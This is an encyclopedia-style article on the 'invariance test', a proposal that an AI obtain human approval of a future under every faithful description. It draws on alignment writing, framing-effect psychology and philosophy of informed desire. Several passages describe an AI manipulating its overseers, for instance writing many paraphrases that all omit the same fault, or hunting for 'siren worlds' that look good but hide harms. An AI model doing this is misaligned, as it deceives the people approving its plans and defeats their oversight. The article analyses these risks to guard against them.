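# Requiring approval of a future to hold under many descriptions of it

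## The problem and the proposed test

The invariance test is a proposed rule for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that seek people's approval for a future before bringing it about. A future passes only if people approve of it under every faithful description, including paraphrases, accounts from the viewpoints of different people who would live in it, and an account by someone who dislikes it. Few works propose the rule by name. Most of the relevant research comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and from the psychology of how wording affects choices.

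The rule responds to a difficulty in designs that use human approval to guide an AI's actions. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one such design in *Approval directed agents*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about alignment. An agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* covers a related idea, based on what a person would want with more knowledge and more time to consider arguments, provided the arguments do not hack the person's brain. Both approaches require someone to write what the person reads.

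One proposal for AI alignment is that an AI should pursue whatever people would approve of once it had explained the outcome to them. A commenter on an online alignment forum replied that nobody can hold an entire future in mind, so the AI would have to describe only some of its features. The commenter asked how those features would be chosen and how anyone could keep that choice from determining the outcome. The commenter's examples were a Christian world that approves an eternity of rest and worship and a world of rationalists that approves a volcano island with catgirls, either of which would bore its inhabitants within minutes. The more futures an AI searches through, the more likely it is to find one that people would approve and then regret. The extreme case is what the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a siren world, a future that looks irresistibly good on inspection but hides something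 terrible.

A description of a future can deceive people without anyone intending it to. In *Like this world but*, Armstrong considers describing worlds through a list of chosen variables, such as whether each person is healthy, happy and free. Some worlds score very well on every variable and are still horrible places to live. A measure that tracks freedom in today's world may stop tracking it in a very different one, and the list may omit something people care about, especially a background condition of their lives they never have to think about. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* includes, as part of building a safe AI, the problem of how a user could check through further questions that a plan is actually acceptable. Letting people ask questions helps only in part, because a person who has never thought about a condition is unlikely to ask about it.

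Summaries of product reviews show on a small scale how selecting facts can change a text's tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) summarise customer reviews, and used another model to label each review and summary positive, neutral or negative. One customer liked a tablet's price, speed and weight, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. The summary by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo included the complaints, the decision to return the tablet, the customisation and the apps, but left out the price, speed and weight. The review was labelled neutral and the summary negative, although every statement in the summary came from the review.

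A later version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa and colleagues, 2025), found such shifts in about a quarter of cases. It also found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary than after reading the original review. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the difference to a positive slant in the summaries. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the researchers recruited 70 people and looked for extreme examples, such as summaries that turned clearly negative reviews into positive ones. The purchase figure therefore shows that a summary can change a reader's verdict, but it is a poor guide to how often a faithful summary does so.

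### Definitions and formula

A future, w, is a possible course of the world, with all its details, that someone could choose to bring about. A framing, d, is one of several descriptions of a future that agree on the facts but differ in wording, emphasis, order, vividness or viewpoint. To agree on the facts, descriptions must contain nothing false and must not contradict one another. They may mention different things, since none can mention everything.

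*Framing Matters* (2026), a study of how presentation affects language models' decisions, kept the options in a decision fixed and varied how they were described. The descriptions differed in which values they brought out (without naming them), their time horizon, and how vivid they made the consequences. With time horizon, rewording an option is hard to separate from selecting which of its consequences to mention. A sentence about this week and a sentence about the long run can both be true of an option but concern different consequences.

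The evaluator is the person or model that reads a description and gives a verdict on the future described. The forum commenter also asked about animals, babies, and people who would exist only if the future came about, none of whom can read a description. Even one willing adult poses a problem. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a person pricing a small violin. In theory, an AI could ask for the price at many times and in many phrasings, and the answers would vary with the time of day and with whether the question accurately described the violin as "handmade". In practice, Armstrong writes, the AI could ask only once or twice before the questions changed the person's attitude. A reader of the post objected that opinions usually improve with longer thought, so the later answers may be better. Either way, a test with dozens of framings needs dozens of fresh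 readers or a model that predicts what one reader would answer. Using many readers mixes differences between people with differences between framings, while using a model makes the result depend on how accurate its predictions are.

The approval score, written A(w, d), is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evaluator approves of future w under framing d. The threshold, t, is the score at or above which a verdict counts as approval. An admissible framing is one that the test accepts as a faithful account of the future, and D(w) is the set of all admissible framings of w. The invariance test is then:

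w passes if A(w, d) ≥ t for every d in D(w).

Equivalently, w passes if its lowest score over the admissible framings reaches the threshold. Adding a framing to D(w) can therefore turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. If D(w) is empty, w passes trivially, so a workable version of the test must require some minimum set of descriptions before it counts any result as a pass.

The closest precedent is Armstrong's *One-step hypothetical preferences*. Armstrong considers all the short interventions, such as a friend's question or an email, that could prompt a person to picture a situation and judge it. Nobody could run them all, so the AI would estimate the results. Armstrong expects the judgements to contradict each other depending on phrasing and timing, and treats the pattern of contradictions as information about what the person values. The invariance test uses the judgements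 more crudely, rejecting a future if the person would refuse it under any admissible phrasing, whatever the pattern.

### A constant verdict and a constant yes

The test's name mentions only invariance, but a future passes only if the evaluator approves of it under every framing. An evaluator will presumably reject a future in which famine kills half of humanity, however it is described, so that future fails the test even though the verdict is invariant.

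The difference between a constant verdict and constant approval matters when reading experiments, because researchers who study framing often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a change of framing reverses the verdict. Suppose some admissible framing reverses the verdict on 20 of 100 futures. Those 20 fail. The other 80 have constant verdicts, but only the ones the evaluator approves of pass, which could be anywhere from none to all of them. A flip rate therefore sets an upper limit on the share of futures that pass but no lower limit, since an evaluator who refuses everything has a flip rate of zero even though no future passes.

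The verdict can stay the same even when the scores vary. With a threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.62 and 0.98 both count as approval despite being far apart, while 0.59 and 0.61 give opposite verdicts despite being nearly equal. The verdict changes only when the scores fall on different sides of the threshold, so readers can't determine whether it changed if a study reports only the average shift in score.

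### Acceptable, or better than the alternative

The score A(w, d) measures whether a future is acceptable, not whether it is better than another. One terrible future may be better than another under every description, even though neither is acceptable. An evaluator may also consistently approve of two excellent futures but change preference between them whenever the descriptions change. Comparisons also require more evaluations, since four descriptions of each future make sixteen possible pairings.

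Some evidence suggests that absolute verdicts are steadier than comparative ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied language models that grade other models' answers. They recorded which answer each grader preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and repeated the grading. When the grader compared the two answers side by side, its preference flipped in about 35% of cases. When it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores flipped in about 9%. In another experiment, all the answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the right result. Separate scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the grader, compared with 2% to 7% for side-by-side comparison.

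These results apply to the invariance test only by analogy, because the graders were open models from 2024 judging chatbot answers, which a reader can see in full. Tripathi and colleagues also note that with separate scoring, raters use the scale differently and scores can miss subtle differences. Some of the stability may come from missing those differences, since a grader that barely distinguishes two answers has little preference to reverse. Missing small differences does limited harm when deciding whether a future is acceptable, but it could barely narrow the choice when picking the best of several acceptable futures.

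### One future, four descriptions

In one hypothetical future, machines do almost all the paid work in a country. Every adult receives an income that covers housing, food and medical care. One public agency sets the amount each year, and no court can review its decision. An evaluator reads four true descriptions of this future, and the threshold for approval is 0.6.

| Framing | Approval score | Verdict |
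|---|---|---|
| Plain summary: "Every adult has an income that covers housing, food and medical care, without needing a job." | 0.90 | Approval |
| Long view: "Children grow up with no memory of families losing their homes over unpaid rent." | 0.82 | Approval |
| Viewpoint of a former carpenter: "I still make chairs, though nobody needs to buy them." | 0.74 | Approval |
| Hostile description: "Every adult lives on an allowance from one agency, and nobody can challenge it in court." | 0.30 | Refusal |

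The lowest score is 0.30, so the future fails. It would have passed under a rule that used the mean score, which is 0.69.

The evaluator may have refused because the hostile description revealed a fault that the other three leave out, the agency's unreviewable power. If so, the three approvals were the mistake. Or the wording may have misled the evaluator. "Allowance" makes an adult sound like a child, and the evaluator might have accepted the same arrangement in plainer terms, much as people accept a state pension whose level the government sets. The future fails the test either way, which protects people in the first case but rejects a good future in the second.

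A fifth description would help to separate the effect of the fact from the effect of the wording. Someone could add the agency's power to the plain summary, in the same tone, and ask a fresh reader to score it. A low score would point to the fact itself, and a score near 0.90 would point to the wording, although a pleasant tone can hide a fault as easily as a hostile one can exaggerate it. The word "handmade" raises the same doubt about the violin. Armstrong asks whether the liking for handmade things is strong and genuine or a passing good feeling, and would consult the person's preferences about which of their preferences should count.

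No general method for sorting such cases is in sight. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews attempts in the alignment literature to distinguish good counsel from manipulation, and concludes that none draws a usable line. Part of the trouble is that even plain true information can change what a person wants. One stopgap the paper reviews, from Max Harms, penalises an AI for both counsel and manipulation. That penalty would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy, so it could hardly describe a future at all.

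### Choices for any working version

Somebody has to decide which descriptions of the future to include. Too few may miss a fault, and too many will let in descriptions that are accurate but unfair. Paraphrases alone are probably not enough. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell expect different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases, and suggest that asking people directly what they prefer may be less accurate than asking what they prefer in light of an argument. This favours including descriptions that give reasons for and against the future.

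Who writes the descriptions matters as much as how many there are. An AI that wants its plan approved and also writes the descriptions can produce a hundred paraphrases that all omit the same fault, so the extra paraphrases add nothing to the first. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows that an agent that learns its future values from people while acting on its present ones has a reason to manipulate the learning. *Models of preferences in distant situations* similarly warns that an AI should not indirectly determine the preferences it will later maximise through the way it puts a person into a situation. Both concern an AI that learns values, but the same worry applies to one that seeks approval. An obvious precaution is to have a separate party write the descriptions, provided that party does not share the AI's interests.

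Designers must also choose how to combine the scores. The invariance test uses the lowest score, which gives every admissible framing a veto. A mean would let strong approvals outweigh a refusal, and rules in between are possible. The law of consent offers a partial analogy for the veto. *Contentment is not consent* (2026), a law article on the confinement of disabled people, argues that valid consent requires understanding the risks and alternatives, but that an objection has force even without that understanding. By the same reasoning, three approvals based on partial descriptions might count for less than one refusal. But the article concerns people refusing what others would do to them, and refusing leaves them at liberty. Refusing a future for a whole country also affects many other people, who must live with whatever happens instead.

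A working version therefore also needs a rule for when nothing passes. With enough hostile descriptions in D(w), every future may fail, including the continuation of present conditions. If the AI then does nothing, the world stays on a course that failed the test. The designers could have the AI look for more futures, lower the threshold, choose the future whose lowest score is highest (a rule called maximin), or return the decision to people along with the descriptions that led them to refuse.

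## Philosophical arguments: can any description be neutral?

If some description of a future were complete and free of slant, the invariance test would need only that one. Full-information theories of what is good for a person depend on something close to such a description. They define a person's good by what the person would want after learning all the facts, so they need those facts to have a settled effect on whoever learns them.

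### From desire to informed desire

The simplest desire theory holds that something is good for a person if the person desires it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The natural fix is to count only what the person would want if informed. But the person must then also know about the alternatives, understand the information and reason well from it. Even choosing between two films requires knowing what effect each would have, and perhaps only someone who has watched both can know that. Full information therefore has to include the experience of every life open to the person.

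Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is a psychological procedure. A person vividly and repeatedly brings all the available relevant information to mind, without anyone arguing with them about values, and sees which desires remain. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, and Don Loeb (1995) quotes the summary "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". A desire that would survive the procedure is rational, and the good is what a person would rationally desire. For example, someone who dreads all dogs because of one childhood bite would repeatedly picture how seldom dogs bite, until the dread faded or proved permanent. Brandt counted information as relevant if having it in mind would change the desire in question.

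Peter Railton (1986) replaced the patient with an adviser. He held that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 explain the change with an example. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed counterpart already knows the time and has no wish to look it up. The counterpart's own desires are therefore a poor guide for the person, though its advice may be a good one. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton also requires full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts.

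### Velleman's objection

David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the facts alone do not determine how a person reacts to them. People take in a fact through one of many possible representations, such as a sentence, a picture or an imagined scene, and their reaction depends partly on which one they get. The instruction to consider all the facts vividly does not specify which representation to use, so it does not determine what a person would end up wanting.

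Suppose someone is deciding whether to train as a night nurse. The job could be represented by a table of shifts, tasks and deaths on the ward, a film of the same shifts, or a nurse's diary of them. The person might want the job after studying the table and lose interest after watching the film, although both include every shift and death. More facts would not settle which reaction counts, and neither would more vividness, because the film and the diary may be equally vivid in different ways. The film shows the patients' faces, while the diary conveys the tiredness.

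A defender of Brandt could answer that repetition would remove these differences. Sometimes it probably would, as when a reader flinches at a word but no longer notices it by the tenth reading. But the defence requires reactions to converge whichever representation comes first, and the theory cannot simply assume this factual claim about human minds. If the person is shown every representation, the order may also affect the outcome, and there are 24 possible orders for four representations and more than three million for ten.

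Under Brandt's definition, a fact is relevant if thinking about it would change a desire, so its relevance can also depend on how it is described. The would-be nurse may be unmoved by the ward's death rate as a percentage, but no longer want the job after seeing the deaths as a list of names. Nobody can therefore list the relevant facts before choosing how to describe them.

Velleman's objection is more serious the more often the representation changes the final desire. Almost anyone would want to avoid torture however it was described, so the theory still gives a definite answer there. The objection is strongest for close choices and unfamiliar ways of life, and a future that an AI proposes may well involve both.

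### One person, many lives

Even a perfect representation of the facts would need a person who could take them all in. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that such a person could exist. Some choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, would make the chooser a different person, with different loves and hates, depending on the option chosen. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves the eater's tastes unchanged. Fully appreciating either a life of sympathetic attention to others or a life of resolute obtuseness requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer one.

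David Sobel raised related objections in 1994. To compare lives fairly, an adviser might live each one in turn, with amnesia in between, and recover all the memories at the end. In Muehlhauser and crazy88's summary, Sobel answers that suddenly remembering a life from a very different standpoint may be quite unlike living it, and that the process might drive the adviser insane. Shemmer accepts the general argument that comparing lives fairly would require occupying conflicting points of view at once, which nobody can do.

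Norlin is less convinced, and says Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems. Norlin suggests avoiding them by requiring only what the person is capable of knowing. This makes the adviser possible again, but the information is now partial, and somebody has to choose which part the person gets.

Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may need traits the actual person lacks. For example, the adviser needs empathy to grasp how much it hurts people when a friend freely points out their faults. If the actual person lacks that empathy, the adviser's wishes may have no authority for them, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. Rosati allows that the advice can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person seek an informed view.

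Shemmer describes a fully informed adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and who now wants the actual person to convert as well. Another adviser with the same information might not have converted. So even full information, presented in a single perfect form, might not settle the verdict.

### Replies, and the way back to the test

A defender could fix a canonical representation, such as plain sentences in chronological order with a number for every quantity. Every question would then have one answer, at least for a given reader, but the defender would have to explain why a person's reaction to that format, and not to a film, should define the person's good. If the reason is that the format brings out the right desires, the defender must already know which desires are right, which the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer finds the same circularity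 in Railton's account, because requiring the adviser to be benevolent brings in the idea of well-being that the account was meant to define.

A fixed format may be useful even if it isn't neutral. Standard food labels make products easier to compare, even though their designers chose to leave some information off. Such omissions are a more serious problem when approving futures, because an AI that knows the format can search for futures that look good when described in it, including bad ones (siren worlds).

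Another reply is to accept that full information sometimes gives no definite answer. Shemmer thinks an account of well-being must give one. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest that a definition of value has to cover every case, but a practical method for finding out what people value needs only reasonable accuracy. They are discussing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". For one person whose possible informed selves disagree, they consider a parliament in which those selves vote and trade. Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) likewise treats disagreement among idealised advisers as a problem of combining their rankings. A parliament can overrule a minority, so it is closer to the averaging rule than to the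 veto in the invariance test.

The remaining reply keeps Brandt's idea of survival and gives up the search for the best presentation. It counts a desire only if it survives every faithful representation of the facts. If R(x) is the set of those representations, the rule is:

x is good for a person if the person would desire x under every r in R(x).

If we replace x with a future w, the representations with admissible framings, and desire with an approval score of at least t, the condition becomes A(w, d) ≥ t for every d in D(w), which is the invariance test. The test therefore requires a set of acceptable descriptions, but none of them has to be neutral. The philosophical difficulty is now deciding which descriptions belong in that set, which would need rules for excluding the others.

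Brandt's patient takes in all the information and ends with one set of desires, whereas the test scores each description separately, ideally with a fresh reader for each. Either method can therefore reject a future that the other would accept. In the example of the country where machines do almost all the paid work, a reader who saw only the hostile description refused, but someone who had read all four might find the future acceptable despite the agency's unreviewable power. Conversely, suppose a future would score 0.95 if it had no faults, and each of four descriptions reveals a different fault that lowers the score by 0.1. Every description scores 0.85, so the future passes a threshold of 0.6. If the effects simply add up, a reader who learned of all four faults would give it 0.55 and refuse. Including a description that combines the others would catch this case, though its author would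 again have to choose an order.

If people approve of a future under some descriptions and reject it under others, it fails the test. According to the reply that accepts indeterminacy, there is no settled answer in such cases. A failure can therefore mean that people reject the future under every description, or only that they have no stable view of it.

Rosati's problem becomes smaller because no reader has to hold every life in mind at once, but it does not disappear. Someone who has never cared about a craft may read the former carpenter's account without understanding what the carpenter has kept or lost. Designers could find a suitable reader for each viewpoint, but then it would be unclear whether different verdicts came from the readers or the descriptions. Psychologists have also argued from experiments that people form some preferences only while answering. If so, there may be no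 earlier verdict for the descriptions to reveal.

### Does agreement show that a future is good?

If people's verdict on a future can change with the wording and no wording has special authority, their approval under one description may be an accident of which description was chosen. Trying other descriptions is a sensible way to find out. But approval under all of them does not prove that the future is good.

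A simple model separates the two claims. Suppose there is a fact about how good a future is, G(w), on the same scale as the approval score. Then:

A(w, d) = G(w) + b(w) + e(w, d).

Here b(w) is the error common to every description of the future, and e(w, d) is the error specific to one description. Comparing descriptions can expose e, which varies between them, but not b. If every description scores 0.8, the future may deserve 0.8, or it may deserve 0.2 and gain 0.6 from an error they all share. Someone who denies that there is a fact G(w) can reject the model, but then there is no fact for agreement between descriptions to indicate.

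An evaluator can make the same error under every description because of their own prejudices, as well as because every description omits the same thing. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper distinguishes two readings of Brandt. On the "democratic" reading, any desire that survives the therapy is rational, whatever the reason it survives. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives only because the person recognises, on independent grounds, that it is rational. The democratic reading counts prejudices as rational if they are too deep for facts to change. Piper argues that Brandt's procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. An evaluator who has despised manual workers since childhood could likewise approve, under every description, of a future that keeps them poor.

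The elite reading connects an approval's survival across descriptions more closely with the good, but only by relying on the person's ability to recognise what is good. Survival is then merely a sign that the person has used that ability. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, discusses a similar evidential view, on which people's preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for them if, among other conditions, they are good judges of it. Consistency across descriptions does not establish that someone is a good judge, because a bad judge can be perfectly consistent.

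Agreement can still be strong evidence when the descriptions mislead people independently of one another. Suppose a single description wins approval for a good future with probability 0.9 and for a bad one with probability 0.3. One approval then triples the odds that the future is good. If five descriptions err independently, five approvals multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. If one omission or prejudice decides all five verdicts, the five approvals together only triple the odds. Paraphrases by a single author are probably close to this second case. Descriptions by people with different knowledge and opposed interests should err more independently, although the same evaluator may bring the same prejudice to each of them. Independence also makes the test harder for good futures to pass. In this example, a good future would win all five approvals only 59% of the time.

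## Philosophical arguments: which descriptions are faithful?

The invariance test can only be as good as D(w), its set of admissible framings. To count as faithful, a description might have to contain only true sentences, omit nothing decisive, emphasize each thing in proportion to its size, be understandable to the evaluator, and not work by altering or overwhelming the evaluator. Each of these five conditions gets some cases wrong, and most of them depend on a judgement about what matters.

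### Where the future ends and the description begins

Designers must first decide which differences between two descriptions are differences between the futures they describe. Economists face the same problem when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) write a choice situation as (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature that may affect what a person chooses but that a planner should ignore when evaluating the options. Examples include the order of the options, which one is the default, and how they are framed. Bernheim and Rangel then rank options by the choices that stay the same across conditions.

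Any feature of a situation could in principle count as part of the option. If every feature did, a job offer read in the morning would be a different option from the same offer read at night. Each option would appear in only one situation, so a choice made there would give no guidance about any other. Under the invariance test, no two descriptions would describe the same future, so every D(w) would contain a single framing and the test would have nothing to compare.

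Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating an option from the conditions under which it is chosen by asking what changes when someone else makes the decision. If a planner chooses whether a person gets a red car or a green one, the car's colour still matters in the same way, so it belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses belongs to the act of choosing, so it is an ancillary condition. By this standard, the number of sick children is part of a future, and the order of the paragraphs is part of its description.

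Other cases are harder. Suppose a country votes to adopt a way of life in one future, and an AI imposes the same way of life on it in another. Many people would care about who made the choice, but delegation changes who makes it, so the standard seems to wrongly treat this difference as irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may disagree about which differences are relevant, and say that their framework at least shows where the disagreement lies.

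The inhabitants' own view of their lives also complicates the question, because a word that seems loaded may describe that view accurately. "Allowance" seemed loaded in the earlier example of a country where every adult receives an income from one agency. If the inhabitants feel like children on an allowance, that feeling is a fact about the future, and a more neutral description leaves it out.

### True sentences that mislead

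Requiring every sentence to be true excludes plain lies, such as a claim that the inhabitants can appeal against the agency's decisions, but true sentences can still give readers a false belief. This condition is probably the easiest to check, and language models can already score whether a rewritten text keeps the facts of the original.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a short report of research finding girls and boys equally good at mathematics. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half read that boys do as well as girls. The researchers then asked which gender was naturally more skilled. Among the 29% of readers who did not mention these sentences as influencing their answer, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. The gap was smaller among the other readers, at 51% and 29%. The question forced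 everyone to pick a gender, so the figures overstate how many people held a firm belief. The difference between the two versions is still large, even though checking each sentence for accuracy would pass both.

A text can also cite all the right evidence and play it down. In *Grounded but Misleading* (2026), An, Ng and colleagues had a language model explain why a message might be a scam. Some explanations mentioned the suspicious words a scam detector had found but offered a harmless reading of them, for example that they "may simply reflect normal activity". Such a hedged sentence is hard to call false. Readers rated these explanations 3.66 on average for resting on evidence, but only 3.00 for helpfulness. The study used 18 messages and the ratings varied widely, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little evidence of how common it is.

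### What a choice of words reveals

Readers learn from a writer's choice of words as well as from what the words mean. Sher and McKenzie base their account of framing on this in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, they note that people can usually see logical equivalence on inspection, but establishing information equivalence requires studying how speakers talk.

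*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that speakers' choice between equivalent descriptions depends on what they know. Speakers are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before. In another experiment, participants describing a research team's record to its manager were more likely to count successes rather than failures when background information made the team look impressive. A listener who hears about 30 successes in 50 projects therefore has some reason to think better of the team than one who hears about 20 failures in 50, even though the two descriptions are equivalent.

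In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect without any difference in wording. Students rated a basketball player's value at 4.93 on a scale of 0 to 10 when he "made 40%" of his shots, and at 3.42 when he "missed 60%". Other students read one of the two versions and estimated how many shots a typical player makes. The average estimate was 49% among those who read "missed" and 42% among those who read "made". A further group read that the player made 40% and missed 60%, along with one of these estimates. They rated him 5.50 if the estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". This gap was about two-thirds the size of the original one, although everyone in this group had read the same description of the player.

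Many people seem to think it is sensible to respond to wording in this way. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. Even when a pie chart showed that both statements described the same results, just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording.

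The invariance test removes the reason for that trust. If a rule requires both wordings, neither is evidence of its writer's opinion. A reader whose verdict changes with the wording may still be inferring an opinion from it, out of a habit that is useful elsewhere.

Readers can discount a description's wording, at least when they know that the writer is working against them. In *Friend or Foe?* (2018), Leong and McKenzie paired 146 students as messengers and guessers. When both scored a point for a correct guess, the messenger's wording carried information and the guesser used it. When the messenger scored only if the guesser was wrong, the wording no longer carried information and guessers stopped drawing inferences from it. In *From preference shifts to information leaks* (2025), Ghasemi, Harris and Newell ran six experiments with 1,211 people in total. Competition between speaker and listener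 consistently reduced the framing effect, but limiting the speaker's choice of wording reduced it only sometimes.

It may therefore not be enough to tell readers that a rule produced the wording. Saying that an opponent wrote it may work better, but could also lead them to dismiss a real fault. The meaning readers take from a description depends partly on who they think wrote it, so an admissibility rule based only on the text is incomplete.

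### Omission, emphasis and the circle

The condition that nothing decisive is missing deals well with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. More people choose the certain result when it is described as "200 people will be saved" than when it is described as "400 people will die". Each description gives only half of the result. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when participants were told both how many people would be saved and how many would not. Another explanation is that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, though McKenzie and colleagues find this reading implausible in similar problems about money.

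When there are only 600 people and two outcomes, it is obvious which half a description leaves out. A whole future has no such list of outcomes, so someone has to decide which facts are decisive.

One standard counts a fact as decisive if learning it would change the evaluator's verdict. Suppose an evaluator would reject any future after learning that members of a religious minority hold high office in it. Every faithful description of such a future would then have to mention this, and the evaluator's prejudice alone would make the future fail the test. To leave the fact out, designers must judge that it ought not to matter. This standard also faces the difficulty that Velleman raised for Brandt, since the same fact may change a verdict when presented in one form but not in another.

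The alternative is to call a fact decisive if it makes a large difference to how good the future is. But applying this standard requires knowing what makes a future good, which people's approval was supposed to tell us. The reasoning goes in a circle:

- To find out whether a future is good, ask whether people approve of it under every faithful description.
- To find out whether a description is faithful, check that it includes every decisive fact.
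- To find out which facts are decisive, work out what makes a future good.

The circularity is less of a problem where people already agree. Almost everyone thinks that early death, severe pain and imprisonment matter, so designers could require every description to include them. They would still be relying on a standard of value, but an uncontroversial one. The list would still omit the unnoticed background conditions that worried Armstrong.

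Requiring an account to emphasize things in proportion to their size runs into the same difficulty. The rule rightly excludes an account that spends nine paragraphs on a broken swimming pool and one sentence on the end of malaria. But it may wrongly exclude an account that dwells on the agency's unreviewable power, which takes up one clause of the law and harms nobody in a year when the agency behaves well. Measured by the number of people harmed so far, that clause is small, but it is very large if we measure how much harm it could allow. Choosing between these measures again requires a value judgement.

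### Understanding and manipulation

Bernheim and Rangel treat some choices as uninformative, so they allow analysts to remove, or prune, situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". Their main reason for removing a situation is that the person was wrong about the options, perhaps because of inattention, forgetting or a bad forecast. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right, and this is not evidence that they want to be hit.

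The evidence for pruning comes from outside the choice. Suppose a person chooses x after hearing a description and y after receiving part of it in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide. A simple test of knowledge is often enough. In the invariance test, designers could ask evaluators factual questions about what they had read and discard a score if the answers showed a misunderstanding.

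A rule that admits only descriptions an ordinary evaluator can understand works well for a description full of undefined legal terms, but badly when the fault itself is hard to understand. Suppose a future's water supply depends on a flaw-prone control system that only a few engineers can follow. The rule would exclude the one description that explains the danger. A simpler description might say that the water supply could fail, but the evaluator would have to take the engineers' word for it.

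The condition against altering or overwhelming the evaluator resembles Bernheim and Rangel's approach to addiction. They argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's system for predicting rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user sees things associated with the drug. They would disregard choices made when those cues are present and rely on choices made in other circumstances. Designers could similarly exclude a description that keeps evaluators awake for two days or exploits a known phobia. But a survivor's plain account of a famine may also overwhelm readers and permanently change what they want, and it may be the account that best conveys what famine is like. Attempts to separate counsel from manipulation have not produced an accepted way to tell these cases apart.

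Asking evaluators which descriptions they trust can lead to an infinite regress. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between choices is just another choice, made under its own conditions. If it conflicts with the original choice, a further choice would have to settle which one counts, and so on. Majority rule is also unreliable, because anyone can multiply the variations of a description. If a hundred paraphrases win approval and one unusual description does not, the unusual one may still be the only one that people understand.

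### Can it be reasonable to change the verdict?

In *Rational framing effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a verdict can change with the description even when nothing is wrong with the description or the reader. His example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who prefers doing his feudal duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and says they can be rational, because each framing brings out real reasons that the other plays down.

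Several critics think Bermúdez has misdescribed the case. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that such preferences hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Macbeth can dislike murder and want the throne, but must still reach one verdict on the act as a whole. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, similarly accuse Bermúdez of confusing preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) objects that people cannot treat two framings as separate objects of preference if they know that both describe the same outcome.

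Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, accept Bermúdez's conclusion but give a different reason for it. People's values may be too imprecise to rank two options, as when a mug is worth somewhere between $5 and $10 to its buyer. Their values may also conflict, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man choosing between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis. If neither option is better by the person's own values, it is not a mistake to choose differently when the options are described differently. Sher and McKenzie add that decision theory offers little guidance on how to resolve such a conflict.

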